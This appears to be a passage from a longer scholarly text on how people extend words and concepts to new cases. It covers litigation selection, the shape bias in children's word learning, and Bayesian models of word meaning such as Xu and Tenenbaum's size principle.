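Famous rulings are a poor guide to how often existing concepts leave new cases unsettled, because people seldom go to court over clear cases. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and each side would spend $10,000 on a trial. If both think the claimant has a 90 per cent chance of winning, she expects to end up with $80,000 and the defendant expects to lose $100,000, so any settlement between those figures suits them both. If each cares only about the money, they will go to trial only when her estimate of her chances exceeds his by more than 20 percentage points. Unclear wording makes such a difference more likely, because both sides can be hopeful about winning.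 George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed this argument in detail in 1984.

Philosophers also tend to pick out hard cases. *Law, Philosophy and the Susceptible Skins of Living Beings* argues that needing a theory to tell whether a concept applies is evidence that the case is unclear, and that ordinary usage often fails to settle such cases. Which cases are selected also depends on what is at stake. The Supreme Court was asked to classify tomatoes only because the tariff treated fruit and vegetables differently.

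People leave almost no record when they extend a concept to an easy new case. Park keepers presumably treat each new model of car as a vehicle without asking anyone, and the decision never appears in a law report. Even in the disputes Martínez studied, all of which had reached a court, about three quarters of people chose the same reading. Agreement may be lower for litigated wording in general, because Martínez included only disputes in which the judge had called the meaning plain. It is probably higher for new cases that nobody thinks worth disputing, but we can't tell from court records how much higher.

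## Children's tendency to extend names by shape

A child who hears a new word may have only one example to go on, whereas the Supreme Court could draw on centuries of people using the word "fruit" when it ruled on tomatoes. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist visiting people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but the word might mean "animal" or "white". Quine also suggested stranger meanings, such as a still-attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not rule these out, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to part of one.

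The strange candidate meanings of "rabbit" make little difference to when people say the word, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts. The ordinary candidates make a large difference, since a child who thinks "rabbit" means "white" will apply it to snow, and one who thinks it means "animal" will apply it to horses. Most children soon use common nouns much as adults do, so they must favour some generalizations over others that fit the same examples, a preference psychologists call an inductive bias. The one they have studied most in word learning is the shape bias, the tendency to extend a new name for a solid object to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or material.

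### A test with a made-up word

In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a U-shaped wooden object two inches wide and called it a "dax". None of them had seen the object or heard the word before. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills, 2012) explains that the other test objects differed from the dax in size, texture or shape. Some were larger, for instance, and others were made of sponge or covered in cloth. The experimenter either held up one object and asked "Is this a dax?" or held up two and asked "Which of these is a dax?" According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, people of all ages went by shape and accepted anything roughly U-shaped as a dax.

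Children chose less systematically when the experimenter did not name the object and asked only which things were alike. In their review *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson, Smith and colleagues concede that the original experiment was too small and its statistical tests too weak by today's standards. Many laboratories have since found the same preference for shape. They often use three test objects, one matching the original only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture or material. A child who guesses will then pick the shape match a third of the time.

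The dax itself does not make shape the right choice. Van der Zee and his co-authors gave a similar test to Gable, a Border collie who knew the names of 43 toys. After ten minutes with a furry dax, Gable chose an object of the same size over a larger one in all ten trials, but chose the matching shape over a different one in only one of eight. In a second test, with another object, he chose the matching size in 13 of 18 trials and the matching shape in 12 of 19, so his preference for size was much less clear. After he had known the dax for 39 days, he tended to choose by texture. One dog cannot show how dogs in general learn words, but Gable shows that a learner can hear a name for an object, remember it, and extend it differently from most children.

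### The average of 71 papers

A recent meta-analysis combined 486 results from 71 papers on young children. It measured the shape bias by an effect size, *d*. For tests in which children choose between objects, *d* is the difference between how often they choose the shape match and how often they would by guessing, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. The average *d* was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.74.

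Suppose children answer four questions, each with three objects to choose from, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.1. Guessing would give an average of 1.33 shape choices out of four. An effect of 0.55 standard deviations would raise this to about 1.9, which is a real but not overwhelming preference for shape.

Results varied widely. Estimated heterogeneity was 0.95, which means that about 95 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance differences in which children took part. For the 435 results on solid objects alone, where every theory predicts a shape bias, the average rose only to 0.60 and heterogeneity stayed at 0.95. Most of the variation was between papers, whose true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.60, about one paper in five has a true effect below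 zero, meaning that children chose shape less often than chance. The confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.74 describes uncertainty about the average, not how far a particular experiment is likely to differ from it.

The analysts found no reliable change in the shape bias with age between 14 months and six and a half years. This is surprising because several individual studies report that the bias grows during the second and third years. Experimenters may adapt their tasks to children's ages, which would hide a trend, and relatively few of the results came from children under two.

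Small studies also tended to report larger effects. One explanation is publication bias, where researchers and journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect. The true average may then be lower than 0.55. But small studies might also use different methods from large ones, and the statistical test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Publication bias would cast more doubt on claims about what strengthens or weakens the shape bias, because these often rest on a few small experiments.

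### What the average says about one child

Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, report scores for individual children. They showed sixteen Israeli three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, called it a "Patoo", and asked which of three others was also a Patoo. Across four sets of objects, the children chose the object that matched in shape an average of 3.1 times. The effect size was about 1.6, roughly three times the average in the meta-analysis. Twelve of the sixteen children chose the shape match at least three times.

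As with the tomato example, an average can conceal two very different groups. If every child had the same 78 per cent chance of choosing shape each time, one would expect about twelve or thirteen of the sixteen to choose it at least three times, which fits the result. But the standard deviation of the scores would be about 0.84, and it was 1.1. The wider spread may mean that some children had a lasting preference for shape and others did not, though sixteen children are too few to be sure.

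Other research gives firmer evidence of lasting differences between children. Kucker and colleagues report that the number of words a child says predicts her shape bias better than her age does. Children who are late to talk, and children with autism or a specific language impairment, do not show the same bias as children whose vocabularies develop more typically. Even a large average effect therefore supports only an uncertain prediction about what a particular child will choose, and taking account of her vocabulary would improve that prediction.

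### Materials, wording and the choices on offer

Barner and Snedeker (2006) summarize a series of studies in which children extended new names for solid objects by shape but preferred to extend names for nonsolid stuff by substance. If an experimenter points to a heap of unfamiliar paste and names it, a child will usually apply the name to the same paste in a different arrangement rather than to a similar heap of something else.

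Grammar can change this tendency. English speakers use count nouns for things they can number ("a cup", "two cups") and mass nouns for stuff ("some sand"). According to Kucker and colleagues, children who hear "a dax" tend to choose the shape match even if the original is nonsolid. English-speaking children who hear "some dax" lean towards the material match, but only if the original is nonsolid. Children can therefore extend a name for the same paste differently depending on whether the experimenter says "a" or "some". In the meta-analysis, mass nouns seemed to weaken the shape bias for solid objects by 0.73, a large amount, but the estimate was so uncertain that the difference could have been due to chance.

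An experimenter who asks "Which of these is a dax?" implies that one of them is. A child who thinks all three objects are daxes still has to choose, and may pick the shape match because it seems the best example. If so, her choice doesn't show everything she would call a dax. Asking about each object separately avoids this problem. In 2005, Andrei Cimpian and Ellen Markman reported finding no shape bias when they did not force children to choose between the objects. But Landau and her colleagues, among others, have found one using separate yes-or-no questions, so the forced choice cannot explain the whole effect.

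When an object has features that suggest an animal, such as googly eyes, English-speaking three-year-olds extend its name only to things that resemble it in several ways, including texture. When an object lacks such features, they extend its name based on shape alone.

Researchers disagree most about the role of function. Diesendruck and Bloom describe a 1978 study by Dedre Gentner in which children aged two to five extended names by shape, older children and teenagers by function, and adults by shape again. Some later experimenters found that even five-year-olds preferred shape to function, while others found that two-year-olds could favor function over shape.

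Bloom suggested that children extend names by shape unless an object's function looks intended. In an experiment where children went by shape, the objects did simple things such as wiping up water, which many materials can do by accident. In another, where they did not, the object could paint four parallel lines, which hardly anything does unless somebody designed it to. Bloom proposed this explanation after the conflicting results were known, but Diesendruck and Bloom cite later experiments that were designed to explain the conflict and whose results fit his proposal.

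### English, Japanese, Mandarin and Tsimane'

Quine thought that children learn to distinguish objects from stuff by learning the grammar of count and mass nouns. In 1991, Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke found that English-speaking two-year-olds who did not yet seem to know this grammar already extended names for objects and for substances differently. Imai and Gentner (1997) point out in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning* that this finding is hard to reconcile with Quine's view.

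Those children had still heard English all their lives, so Imai and Gentner compared English-speaking children with speakers of Japanese, which does not mark the distinction between count and mass nouns throughout its grammar as English does. Both groups extended names for complex artifacts by shape, but Japanese children relied less on shape for simple solid objects made of a single material and with no obvious function. A moulded lump of wax, for instance, can be seen as an object with a shape or as a piece of wax. Children's language seems to matter most when an object can easily be seen either way.

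Kaveri Subrahmanyam and Hsin-Hua Chen found in 2006 that three-year-old speakers of English and Mandarin both extended names by shape. English-speaking four-year-olds and adults did so too, but Mandarin-speaking four-year-olds and adults extended names by material. If this pattern is reliable, the two groups began with much the same tendency and diverged as they learned more of their languages. The way a child first extends names therefore need not be the way she extends them as an adult.

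Languages can also draw attention to differences that English doesn't mark. Japanese speakers use one verb, *iru*, to say that an animal or person is somewhere, and another, *aru*, for inanimate things. Kucker and colleagues describe experiments in which children saw objects with four short pipe cleaners attached, which could be taken for limbs. Japanese-speaking children who heard the sentences for living things extended the name only to objects that matched in both shape and texture, as if the originals were animals. English-speaking children extended it to anything of the same shape, as if the originals were artifacts.

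Differences between cultures may come from the objects people see rather than from grammar. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues compared people in the United States with speakers of Tsimane' in the Bolivian Amazon, who see fewer manufactured objects. Factories produce many things that share a shape but vary in colour, such as balls and toy cars, while plants of one species vary more in their details. American children and adults were more likely than the Tsimane' to extend new names by shape rather than by material or colour. The Tsimane' still systematically avoided extending a name to objects that had nothing in common with the original, so they were not simply guessing. As with the cartoon faces, people may find it easier to agree about what a word excludes than about what it covers.

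*Making an Ontology* reviews evidence that children learning Korean, Japanese, English and Spanish all tend to name rigid things by shape, nonsolid substances by material, and models of animals by shape and texture.

The meta-analysis did not find a reliable difference between languages. The average effect was 0.63 for English, German and Spanish and about 0.40 for the other languages, a gap that could be due to chance. But 405 of the 486 results came from English speakers, and only three came from the Tsimane'. Other languages had so few results that the analysts had to group Japanese and Tsimane' speakers together, although there is no obvious reason to expect them to be alike. The analysts therefore warn against taking their result as evidence that languages do not differ.

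### Learning to attend to shape

One explanation of the shape bias is that children learn it from their first nouns. Many of these, such as "ball", "cup" and "spoon", name things of similar shape. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, propose four steps:

1. A child learns that this thing is a ball and so is that one.
2. She notices that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, so she can recognize new ones.
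3. She notices something that her categories have in common, which is that things with the same name usually have the same shape.
4. She attends to shape whenever she hears a new name for an object, and so learns new names faster.

In the third step, the child generalizes from words she knows, such as "ball" and "cup", to new ones. She expects daxes to share a shape before she has seen one. Researchers have shown with several kinds of computer model, including Bayesian ones, that a learner can acquire such an expectation from examples.

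Smith and colleagues tried to teach children to extend names by shape earlier than they usually do. Eight 17-month-olds, too young to do this systematically, came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with two "wifs", two "zups", two "daxes" and two "lugs". Objects with the same name matched in shape but differed in size, colour and texture. In the eighth week, the experimenter tested whether the children extended these names to new objects, and in the ninth, whether they extended new names, such as "nim" and "teema", by shape. Another eight children took the tests without the training.

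In a second experiment with 24 new children, one group repeated the training. Another played with the same objects but never heard names for them, and a third learned names for pairs that matched in colour or texture instead of shape. Guessing would have produced 33 per cent in both columns of the table.

| Training | Chose the match for a trained category | Chose the shape match for a new object and name |
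|---|---|---|
| Names for shape categories, first experiment | 88% | 70% |
| None | 36% | 34% |
| Names for shape categories, second experiment | 66% | 65% |
| The same objects without names | 62% | 32% |
| Names for colour and texture categories | 67% (by colour or texture) | 34% |

The children who never heard names had evidently noticed the shapes of the objects they played with, but they did not carry this attention to shape over to new objects, so hearing names seems to have been necessary for that. Each group had only eight children, but the second experiment repeated the main result, and all three groups had spent similar amounts of time with the experimenter.

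The training also affected children's vocabularies outside the laboratory. Parents in the first experiment reported that the trained children gained about 41 new object names in eight weeks and the other children about 14, but that both groups gained similar numbers of other words.

Larissa Samuelson, a member of the same team, obtained similar results with a larger set of words in *Statistical regularities in vocabulary guide language acquisition* (2002). She first showed that a simple neural network could acquire a shape bias from the nouns that children learn early. The network also wrongly extended names for nonsolid substances by shape, as did children aged 15 to 20 months who had intensive practice with twelve typical noun categories. Children who learned an atypical set of nouns, or no new ones, did not develop a shape bias. The errors with nonsolid substances are good evidence that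 attention to shape is learned, because shape is a poor guide to what a puddle or a smear is made of.

These toddlers resemble Wilson's islanders, whose word "bird" came to cover aeroplanes or not depending on how they first encountered one. Wilson invented his example, but Smith and colleagues randomly assigned real children to receive the training or not. The training changed how children later extended "nim", even though the nim and the English language were the same for both groups.

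### Shape as a clue to what something is

Diesendruck and Bloom think children care about shape for a different reason. On their view, a child takes "dax" to name a kind of thing, and she goes by shape because objects of the same kind usually have similar shapes. Chairs are shaped alike because people make them to sit on, and dogs are shaped alike because of their biology. If so, she should rely on shape whenever she wants to know what kind of thing something is, even if nobody has given it a name.

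To test this, they gave other three-year-olds the same objects without naming them. They asked some children which one was "of the same kind" as the original and others which one "goes with" it. They then repeated the experiment with two-year-olds. The table gives the average number of shape choices out of four, followed by how many children chose shape at least three times.

| Question | Three-year-olds | Two-year-olds |
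|---|---|---|
| Which is also a Patoo? | 3.1 (12 of 16) | 2.9 (12 of 16) |
| Which is of the same kind? | 3.2 (12 of 16) | 3.1 (11 of 16) |
| Which goes with this? | 1.9 (6 of 16) | 1.4 (2 of 14) |

Earlier researchers had usually compared naming only with questions like the last one, and concluded that the shape bias was special to names. Diesendruck and Bloom showed that it also appears when children think about kinds. In another experiment, they told children either a fact about the kind of thing an object was, such as that it came from a particular factory, or a fact about that one object, such as that it was a birthday present. They then asked which other object this was true of. Children chose shape more often for facts about the kind (2.7 times out of four) than for facts about the one object (2.0). The second figure was still above chance, which they had not predicted. They suggest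 that children who thought there must be a correct answer fell back on shape.

Their results do not show where the bias comes from. The two-year-olds were two years and eight months old on average and had already learned many nouns. Diesendruck and Bloom acknowledge that the children might have acquired the bias from names, as Smith and colleagues propose, and then applied it to other questions. Children may also have learned the expression *same kind* alongside names for things, although that would not explain why they treated facts about factories and birthday presents differently.

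### What each explanation predicts for a new object

Suppose an experimenter shows a child a plain wooden arch, calls it a "dax", and asks her which is also a dax, a plastic arch or a wooden ball. Both explanations predict that she will choose the plastic arch, so the standard task cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when the child, the question or the object is less typical.

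| Situation | Learned attention | Shape as a clue to kind |
|---|---|---|
| The child knows very few nouns | No consistent preference for shape | Shape, if she understands that names stand for kinds |
| Someone asks about kinds without giving a name | No preference, unless her habit has spread beyond names | Shape |
| She has learned names for categories based on colour or texture | Less attention to shape | Shape, unless she now thinks it a poor clue |
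| She learns that the arch is a specially designed tool | Still shape, if she has learned to attend only to appearance | Objects designed for the same use |

The training studies support learned attention in the first and third situations, while Diesendruck and Bloom's experiments and some of the research on function support their view in the second and fourth. Each explanation can account for some of the other's evidence. For example, hearing names might help toddlers notice kinds, which would explain why playing with unnamed objects was not enough.

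Children can also learn to attend to what an object does rather than how it looks. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, spent seven weeks teaching twelve 17-month-olds names for objects while showing them what the objects did. These children began to extend new names by function, while twelve others who saw the same objects without names or demonstrations did not. So function is not too difficult for toddlers to use, and different early experience could have given them a bias toward something other than shape.

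Most likely, experience with names shapes what children attend to, and by about two and a half they also use what they know about an object to work out what kind of thing it is. This matters for whether a child's first choice settles what she means. If she has only a habit of matching shapes, the plastic arch is a dax for her. If she takes "dax" to name a kind, she may think she made a mistake when she learns that the original was a tool and the plastic arch is a toy. Burge's patient reacted similarly when he learned what arthritis was.

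### How similar a shape has to be

Kucker and colleagues describe the shape bias as a child's first best guess about a category, before she learns much more about cups and purses than their shapes. An English-speaking child choosing between solid artifacts after hearing "a dax" will fairly dependably choose by shape. The prediction is less certain if any of these conditions is missing. Asked the same question about a simple lump of wax, an American four-year-old might choose another lump of that shape, while a Chinese four-year-old might choose more wax. Neither would be misunderstanding the example, because the lump fits both generalizations.

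Even a child who always extends names by shape has to decide which shapes are similar enough. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, point out that the shape match in the standard task usually copies the original's shape exactly, while the other objects share no parts with the original. Members of real categories match less closely. A kitchen chair and an overstuffed armchair, for example, both have a seat and a back, but their outlines are very different.

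To find out when children can recognize objects despite such differences, Yee and colleagues built grey models of things such as ice creams and aeroplanes from two to four simple blocks. They tested 55 children aged 18 to 24 months on these models and on the standard task, and followed another ten children for up to six months. Children learned to recognize the models before they developed a shape bias. What a child counts as the same shape thus depends on how she has learned to see objects, and this changes while she is learning her first nouns.

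The standard task does not test intermediate shapes. A child who picks the U-shaped toy over a straight one has shown that she uses shape to extend the name, but she may have no settled view about whether a V-shaped toy is a dax.

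## How far shared learning biases narrow the possibilities

A child who extends names by shape still has to work out how broad a category a new word covers. If someone points to a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Calling a second and third Dalmatian "fep" would fit all three meanings too, but people who hear the word only for Dalmatians usually come to think it means Dalmatians.

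Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this as a reaction to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be odd for every example to be a Dalmatian. Their mathematical model of this idea can also be used to calculate how far people who start with different expectations will agree about a new thing.

### The size principle

In the model, a learner has several candidate meanings in mind, each of which covers a certain set of things. She gives each meaning a prior probability, which is how plausible she finds it before she sees any examples. She also assumes that the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word applies to. If a meaning covers 20 things, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/20, and the chance of picking a particular series of three is (1/20)<sup>3</sup>. After *n* examples that all fit a meaning,

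posterior probability ∝ prior probability × (1/size)<sup>*n*</sup>,

where the size is the number of things the meaning covers. A meaning that fails to fit any of the examples gets a probability of zero, and the learner scales the rest so that they add up to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle, because it favours smaller meanings more strongly with each example. To decide whether the word applies to a new thing, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that cover it.

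How a learner extends a word depends heavily on her prior. If she gave every possible set of things the same prior probability, the most probable meaning would always be the smallest set that fits the examples, which contains only the examples themselves. That meaning would give her no reason to apply the word to anything else. The prior also keeps her from taking "green" to mean grue.

Suppose that Anna and Beth both see one Dalmatian and hear the word "fep". It could mean "Dalmatian", which covers 4 things, "dog", which covers 20, or "animal", which covers 100. Anna's priors for these meanings are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Beth more strongly expects a word for dogs, and her priors are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2.

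Anna's scores for the three meanings are 0.2/4 = 0.05, 0.6/20 = 0.03 and 0.2/100 = 0.002, which add up to 0.082. A poodle is a fep if the word means "dog" or "animal", so she gives this a probability of (0.03 + 0.002)/0.082 = 0.39. The table shows how both learners' probabilities change after three Dalmatians.

| New thing | Anna, one example | Beth, one example | Anna, three examples | Beth, three examples |
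|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Dalmatian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A poodle | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

After one example, Beth would probably call a poodle a fep and Anna probably would not. After three, both would probably say it isn't one. They agree from the start that another Dalmatian is a fep, because every meaning they are considering covers it.

### Mr. Frog's toys

Xu and Tenenbaum first tested 22 students at MIT and Stanford. A puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke another language, wanted help finding all the "feps" among 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The students saw either one example or three. After seeing one example (a Dalmatian, a green pepper or a yellow truck), they chose 96 per cent of the photographs of that narrow kind, 76 per cent of the other dogs, peppers or trucks, and only 9 per cent of the other animals, vegetables or vehicles.

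Xu and Tenenbaum then tested 36 children aged three and four with real toys. They tested another 36 with a simpler procedure in which the experimenter held up one toy at a time and asked, "Is this a fep?" The table shows how often people extended the word to the middle level, such as from a Dalmatian to other breeds of dog.

| Participants | After one example | After three of the same narrow kind | After three of different kinds, such as three breeds of dog |
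|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 76% | 16% | 91% |
| Children choosing freely | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| Children answering yes or no | 40% | 6% | 75% |

In the last of these experiments, children in the one-example group heard the name three times for the same toy. They heard it as often as the children who saw three toys, but extended it more widely. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that children track how many different things have the name, not just how often they hear it.

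Who chooses the examples also matters. In a related study, Xu and Tenenbaum found that children and adults did not narrow the meaning if they had picked the second and third examples themselves, trying to choose correctly. A learner who deliberately picks two more things like the first should expect all three to be alike. In the model, the probabilities then stay where they were after one example, at 0.39 for Anna and 0.76 for Beth.

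Xu and Tenenbaum made the model's list of candidate meanings by asking the adults how similar the things in the photographs were and having a computer group them into a tree, with Dalmatians inside dogs and dogs inside animals. The model's predictions correlated with the adults' average choices at 0.89. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the priors for the middle-level meanings "dog", "pepper" and "truck" by ten. But this change did not improve the fit for children, which was 0.91 without it and 0.89 with it. Adults may have learned from long experience that people usually name things at the middle level.

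Xu and Tenenbaum used a single tree for all learners, which they acknowledge was a simplification. Because they assumed in their model that everyone has the same candidates and priors, their experiments cannot show that this is true.

### Side by side or one at a time

The students could easily compare the three examples because they saw them all at once. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected that this comparison produced the effect by drawing attention to details the examples shared. They tested 58 adults in three experiments. When the examples appeared together, people extended the word to 48 per cent of the middle-level items after one example and 11 per cent after three, much as Xu and Tenenbaum had found.

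When the three examples appeared one at a time, for a second each, the result reversed. People chose 31 per cent of the middle-level items after one example and 53 per cent after three. Spencer and colleagues then showed six examples one at a time. With Anna's and Beth's categories, each example makes "Dalmatian" five times more probable relative to "dog", so six examples should make it 15,625 (5<sup>6</sup>) times more probable. But people still chose 52 per cent of the middle-level items after six examples, compared with 40 per cent after one, a difference that could have been due to chance.

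Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the studies also differed in other ways, particularly in the order of their questions. Xu and Tenenbaum's students had answered the one-example questions first, while Spencer and colleagues had asked the several-example questions first whenever they showed the examples one at a time. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 50 online participants each, varying the timing, the order of the questions and two other details. The table gives the range of effect sizes (*d*), where a positive number means that people extended the word less widely after three examples than after one.

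| Order of questions | Examples shown together | Examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One-example questions first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three-example questions first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Lewis and Frank reproduced both earlier results, but order made far more difference than timing. They suggest that people who had already seen three chilli peppers treated the single one as a fourth example, and so kept the narrow meaning. People did this even when the single pepper had a different name, which is a little surprising. Lewis and Frank think participants may not have paid much attention to the names.

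Spencer and colleagues had checked for an effect of order in two extra experiments. In these, the examples appeared together but the three-example questions came first. They concluded that order did not matter. But the gap between one and three examples was 38 percentage points in their first experiment, where either kind of question could come first, and only 8 and 4 points in the extra experiments.

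Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation*, avoided the problem of order by comparing different people. In their unpublished study of 511 online participants, the effect appeared whether people saw the examples together or one at a time.

The effect is therefore well established in adults, but the size principle may not be the right explanation. Caplan's *Word learning as category formation* (2025) reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data using only the questions that each person answered first. Three examples led to narrower meanings than one, but people also extended words more widely when they saw the examples one at a time, and the size principle does not explain why timing would matter.

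Caplan proposes that a learner forms a category from what she sees first and revises it only if a later example does not fit. If she sees three Dalmatians side by side, she is likely to notice the spots. If they appear one at a time, the first may suggest "dog", and she keeps that category because the others fit it too. In Caplan's computer simulations, this procedure produced both effects without comparing the probabilities of all the candidate meanings.

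### Disagreement after one example

People varied widely around the average of 48 per cent in Spencer and colleagues' first experiment, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. An even spread between choosing none of the six middle-level items and choosing all of them would have given a standard deviation of about 33, and the largest possible was about 50. Many people must therefore have chosen nearly all of these items or nearly none, as one would expect if some were like Beth and others like Anna.

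After people saw three examples together, the average fell to 11 per cent and the standard deviation to 25. Most people left out the middle-level items, although a few still chose many of them. People don't need the same priors to agree in this way, since Anna and Beth also came to give similar answers without changing their priors.

The effect also varies with the things people are naming, so a result for one kind of thing may not hold for another. Caplan reports that the gap between one and three examples was about 50 percentage points for Dalmatians and other dogs in one study, but only 10 points or less for goldfish and other fish.

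### When more examples do not help

Anna and Beth came to agree because their candidate meanings differed in size. If two meanings are the same size and both fit every example, the factor (1/size)<sup>*n*</sup> is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however many examples a learner sees.

The word "mother" was in this position before egg donation. One candidate meaning was the woman who supplied the egg, and the other was the woman who gave birth. Every child has one of each, so the two meanings cover the same number of pairs of mother and child. Suppose a learner in 1900 was inclined, without ever thinking about it, to give the first meaning a prior of 0.9 and the second 0.1. After *n* examples the ratio between them would be

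(0.9/size<sup>*n*</sup>)/(0.1/size<sup>*n*</sup>) = 9.

It would still be 9 after a million examples. A learner with the opposite priors would have agreed with her about every mother either of them had ever met, but would have disagreed with her about the first surrogate they encountered.

Few pairs of meanings are exactly equal in size, but a small difference matters only after many examples. If one meaning covers 20 things and the other 21, ten examples favour the smaller by a factor of only 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.6. The size principle can also mislead a learner about things that nobody could have shown her. If none of the feps she is shown is a poodle, that is evidence that poodles are not feps, because the speaker could have pointed to one. But nobody in 1900 could have pointed to a surrogate mother, so the lack of such an example then was no evidence about what "mother" meant.

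When two meanings fit the same examples, learners can sometimes choose between them by treating one as covering fewer things. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a 2002 experiment in which Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell showed people an irregular lump of unfamiliar material and asked whether they would rather call it "a blicket" or "some blicket". People preferred "some blicket", as if the word named the material. But after seeing several lumps with the same irregular shape, they switched to "a blicket". Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that there are more distinct shapes than materials, so each shape covers fewer things and a repeated shape is a greater coincidence than a repeated material. This explanation depends on how finely people distinguish shapes and materials, which may vary between speakers of different languages.

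### Biases about names and kinds

Children also tend to assume that a new word names something they have no name for. In the usual test of this mutual exclusivity effect, an experimenter puts a ball and a whisk in front of a child who knows the word "ball" but not "whisk", and says "Show me the dax." Most children choose the whisk. *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) combined 146 results from 48 papers and found an average effect size of 1.27 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.55). That is more than twice the average for the shape bias, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

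The effect's strength depends on age and experience. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Justin Halberda in which 14-month-olds preferred the familiar object, 16-month-olds had no preference and 17-month-olds preferred the new one. Other studies found a weaker effect in children learning more than one language, who often hear two names for the same thing. In their own experiments, Lewis and colleagues found a stronger effect in children with larger vocabularies, and giving children more experience with the familiar object's name strengthened it.

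Mutual exclusivity helps a child work out which object a speaker means, but it gives her little help in working out what else the word covers, and can even mislead her. If she applied it strictly, she could never accept that something called a dog is also an animal and a Dalmatian. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, a learner can treat mutual exclusivity as a soft bias by giving a lower prior to meanings that overlap with those of words she knows.

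In 1986, Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman tested whether four-year-olds rely more on kind or on appearance when they extend facts. For example, they told children one fact about a flamingo and a different one about a bat, then asked which was true of a blackbird that looked more like the bat. Children tended to choose the flamingo's fact when they heard that the flamingo and the blackbird were both birds. They seemed to expect members of a kind to share properties that aren't visible. The same expectation may also explain why older children think Keil's raccoon stays a raccoon after surgery.

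Matching the word "bird" could explain what these children did, but not why a child extends a fact from a "bunny" to a "rabbit". *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization* discusses the possibility that, because people often use those two words together, hearing one may bring the other to mind without any reasoning about kinds.

Whichever explanation is right, the experimenter had already told the children that the blackbird was a bird. A child who relies on names in this way can extend facts to an unfamiliar animal once someone has classified it, but until then she has to use other clues.

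### Expectations learned from earlier words

Biases like these need not be present from birth. In 2007, Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum showed how a learner can acquire a prior from experience. They used Nelson Goodman's example of bags of marbles. Suppose you empty several bags and find that some contain only black marbles and the others only white. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you will expect the rest to be black too.

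Their model learns two things from the earlier bags. One is the overall share of each colour, β. The other is a number, α, which is low if each bag has mostly one colour and high if the bags are mixed. The chance that a second marble from a new bag will match the first is then

(αβ + 1)/(α + 1).

If half of all marbles are black, β is 0.5. After one black marble is drawn, the chance that a second from the same bag will also be black is 0.95 if the bags are uniform (α = 0.1) and 0.55 if they are mixed (α = 10).

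A child who learns that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape can expect a new name to apply to objects of the same shape too. Kemp and his colleagues showed that their model could acquire this shape bias from a few categories like those that Smith and colleagues taught to toddlers. By the same calculation, a child whose first words each named things with the same texture would learn a texture bias instead.

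A learned expectation of this kind applies even to names the child has never heard, but it has the same limit as the size principle. Chairs are alike in both shape and use, and so are cups and spoons. A child who has met only such categories has learned that shape and use both matter, but not which matters more, so she cannot work out from the expectation alone whether something shaped like a spoon but designed as a key is a spoon.

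### Ordinary agreement and a common prior

People agree on how to classify most ordinary new things, such as a Dalmatian they have never seen before. This may be because they share a few candidate meanings, all of which cover the new Dalmatian. Or they may share a much more detailed human prior, which also favours particular answers about unusual cases such as surrogate mothers and giant cats.

People seem to share a tendency to ignore almost every set of things that a word could logically stand for. Xu and Tenenbaum built their tree from 39 photographs, which can form about 550 billion sets. The tree contained only a few dozen of these, but they were enough to predict adults' average choices closely. Adults who saw a Dalmatian chose a vegetable or vehicle less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

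But this agreement doesn't show that people weigh the remaining candidates in the same way. Anna and Beth would agree about every new Dalmatian whatever their priors were, and three examples were enough to bring their judgments about poodles close together. The learners in 1900 could have agreed about every mother while having opposite priors. To find out whether people share a prior, one has to ask about cases where the prior affects the answer, such as when a learner has seen only one example or when two meanings fit equally well.

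People often disagree in such cases. They differed widely in how far they extended the word "fep" after seeing a single example, and adults extended it further than children did. The Princeton students disagreed about whether an accident had turned a bird-like creature into an insect, although they would presumably have agreed about any ordinary bird.

People who share a prior may still give different answers. If everyone gave the meaning "dog" a probability of 0.76 and then picked a meaning at random in proportion to its probability, about a quarter of them would choose something else. Perfors (2014) explains that when people do not behave as a Bayesian model predicts, researchers can ask whether the cause is limited memory or a different prior from the one they assumed. This flexibility is useful, but it means that disagreement alone cannot refute a common prior.

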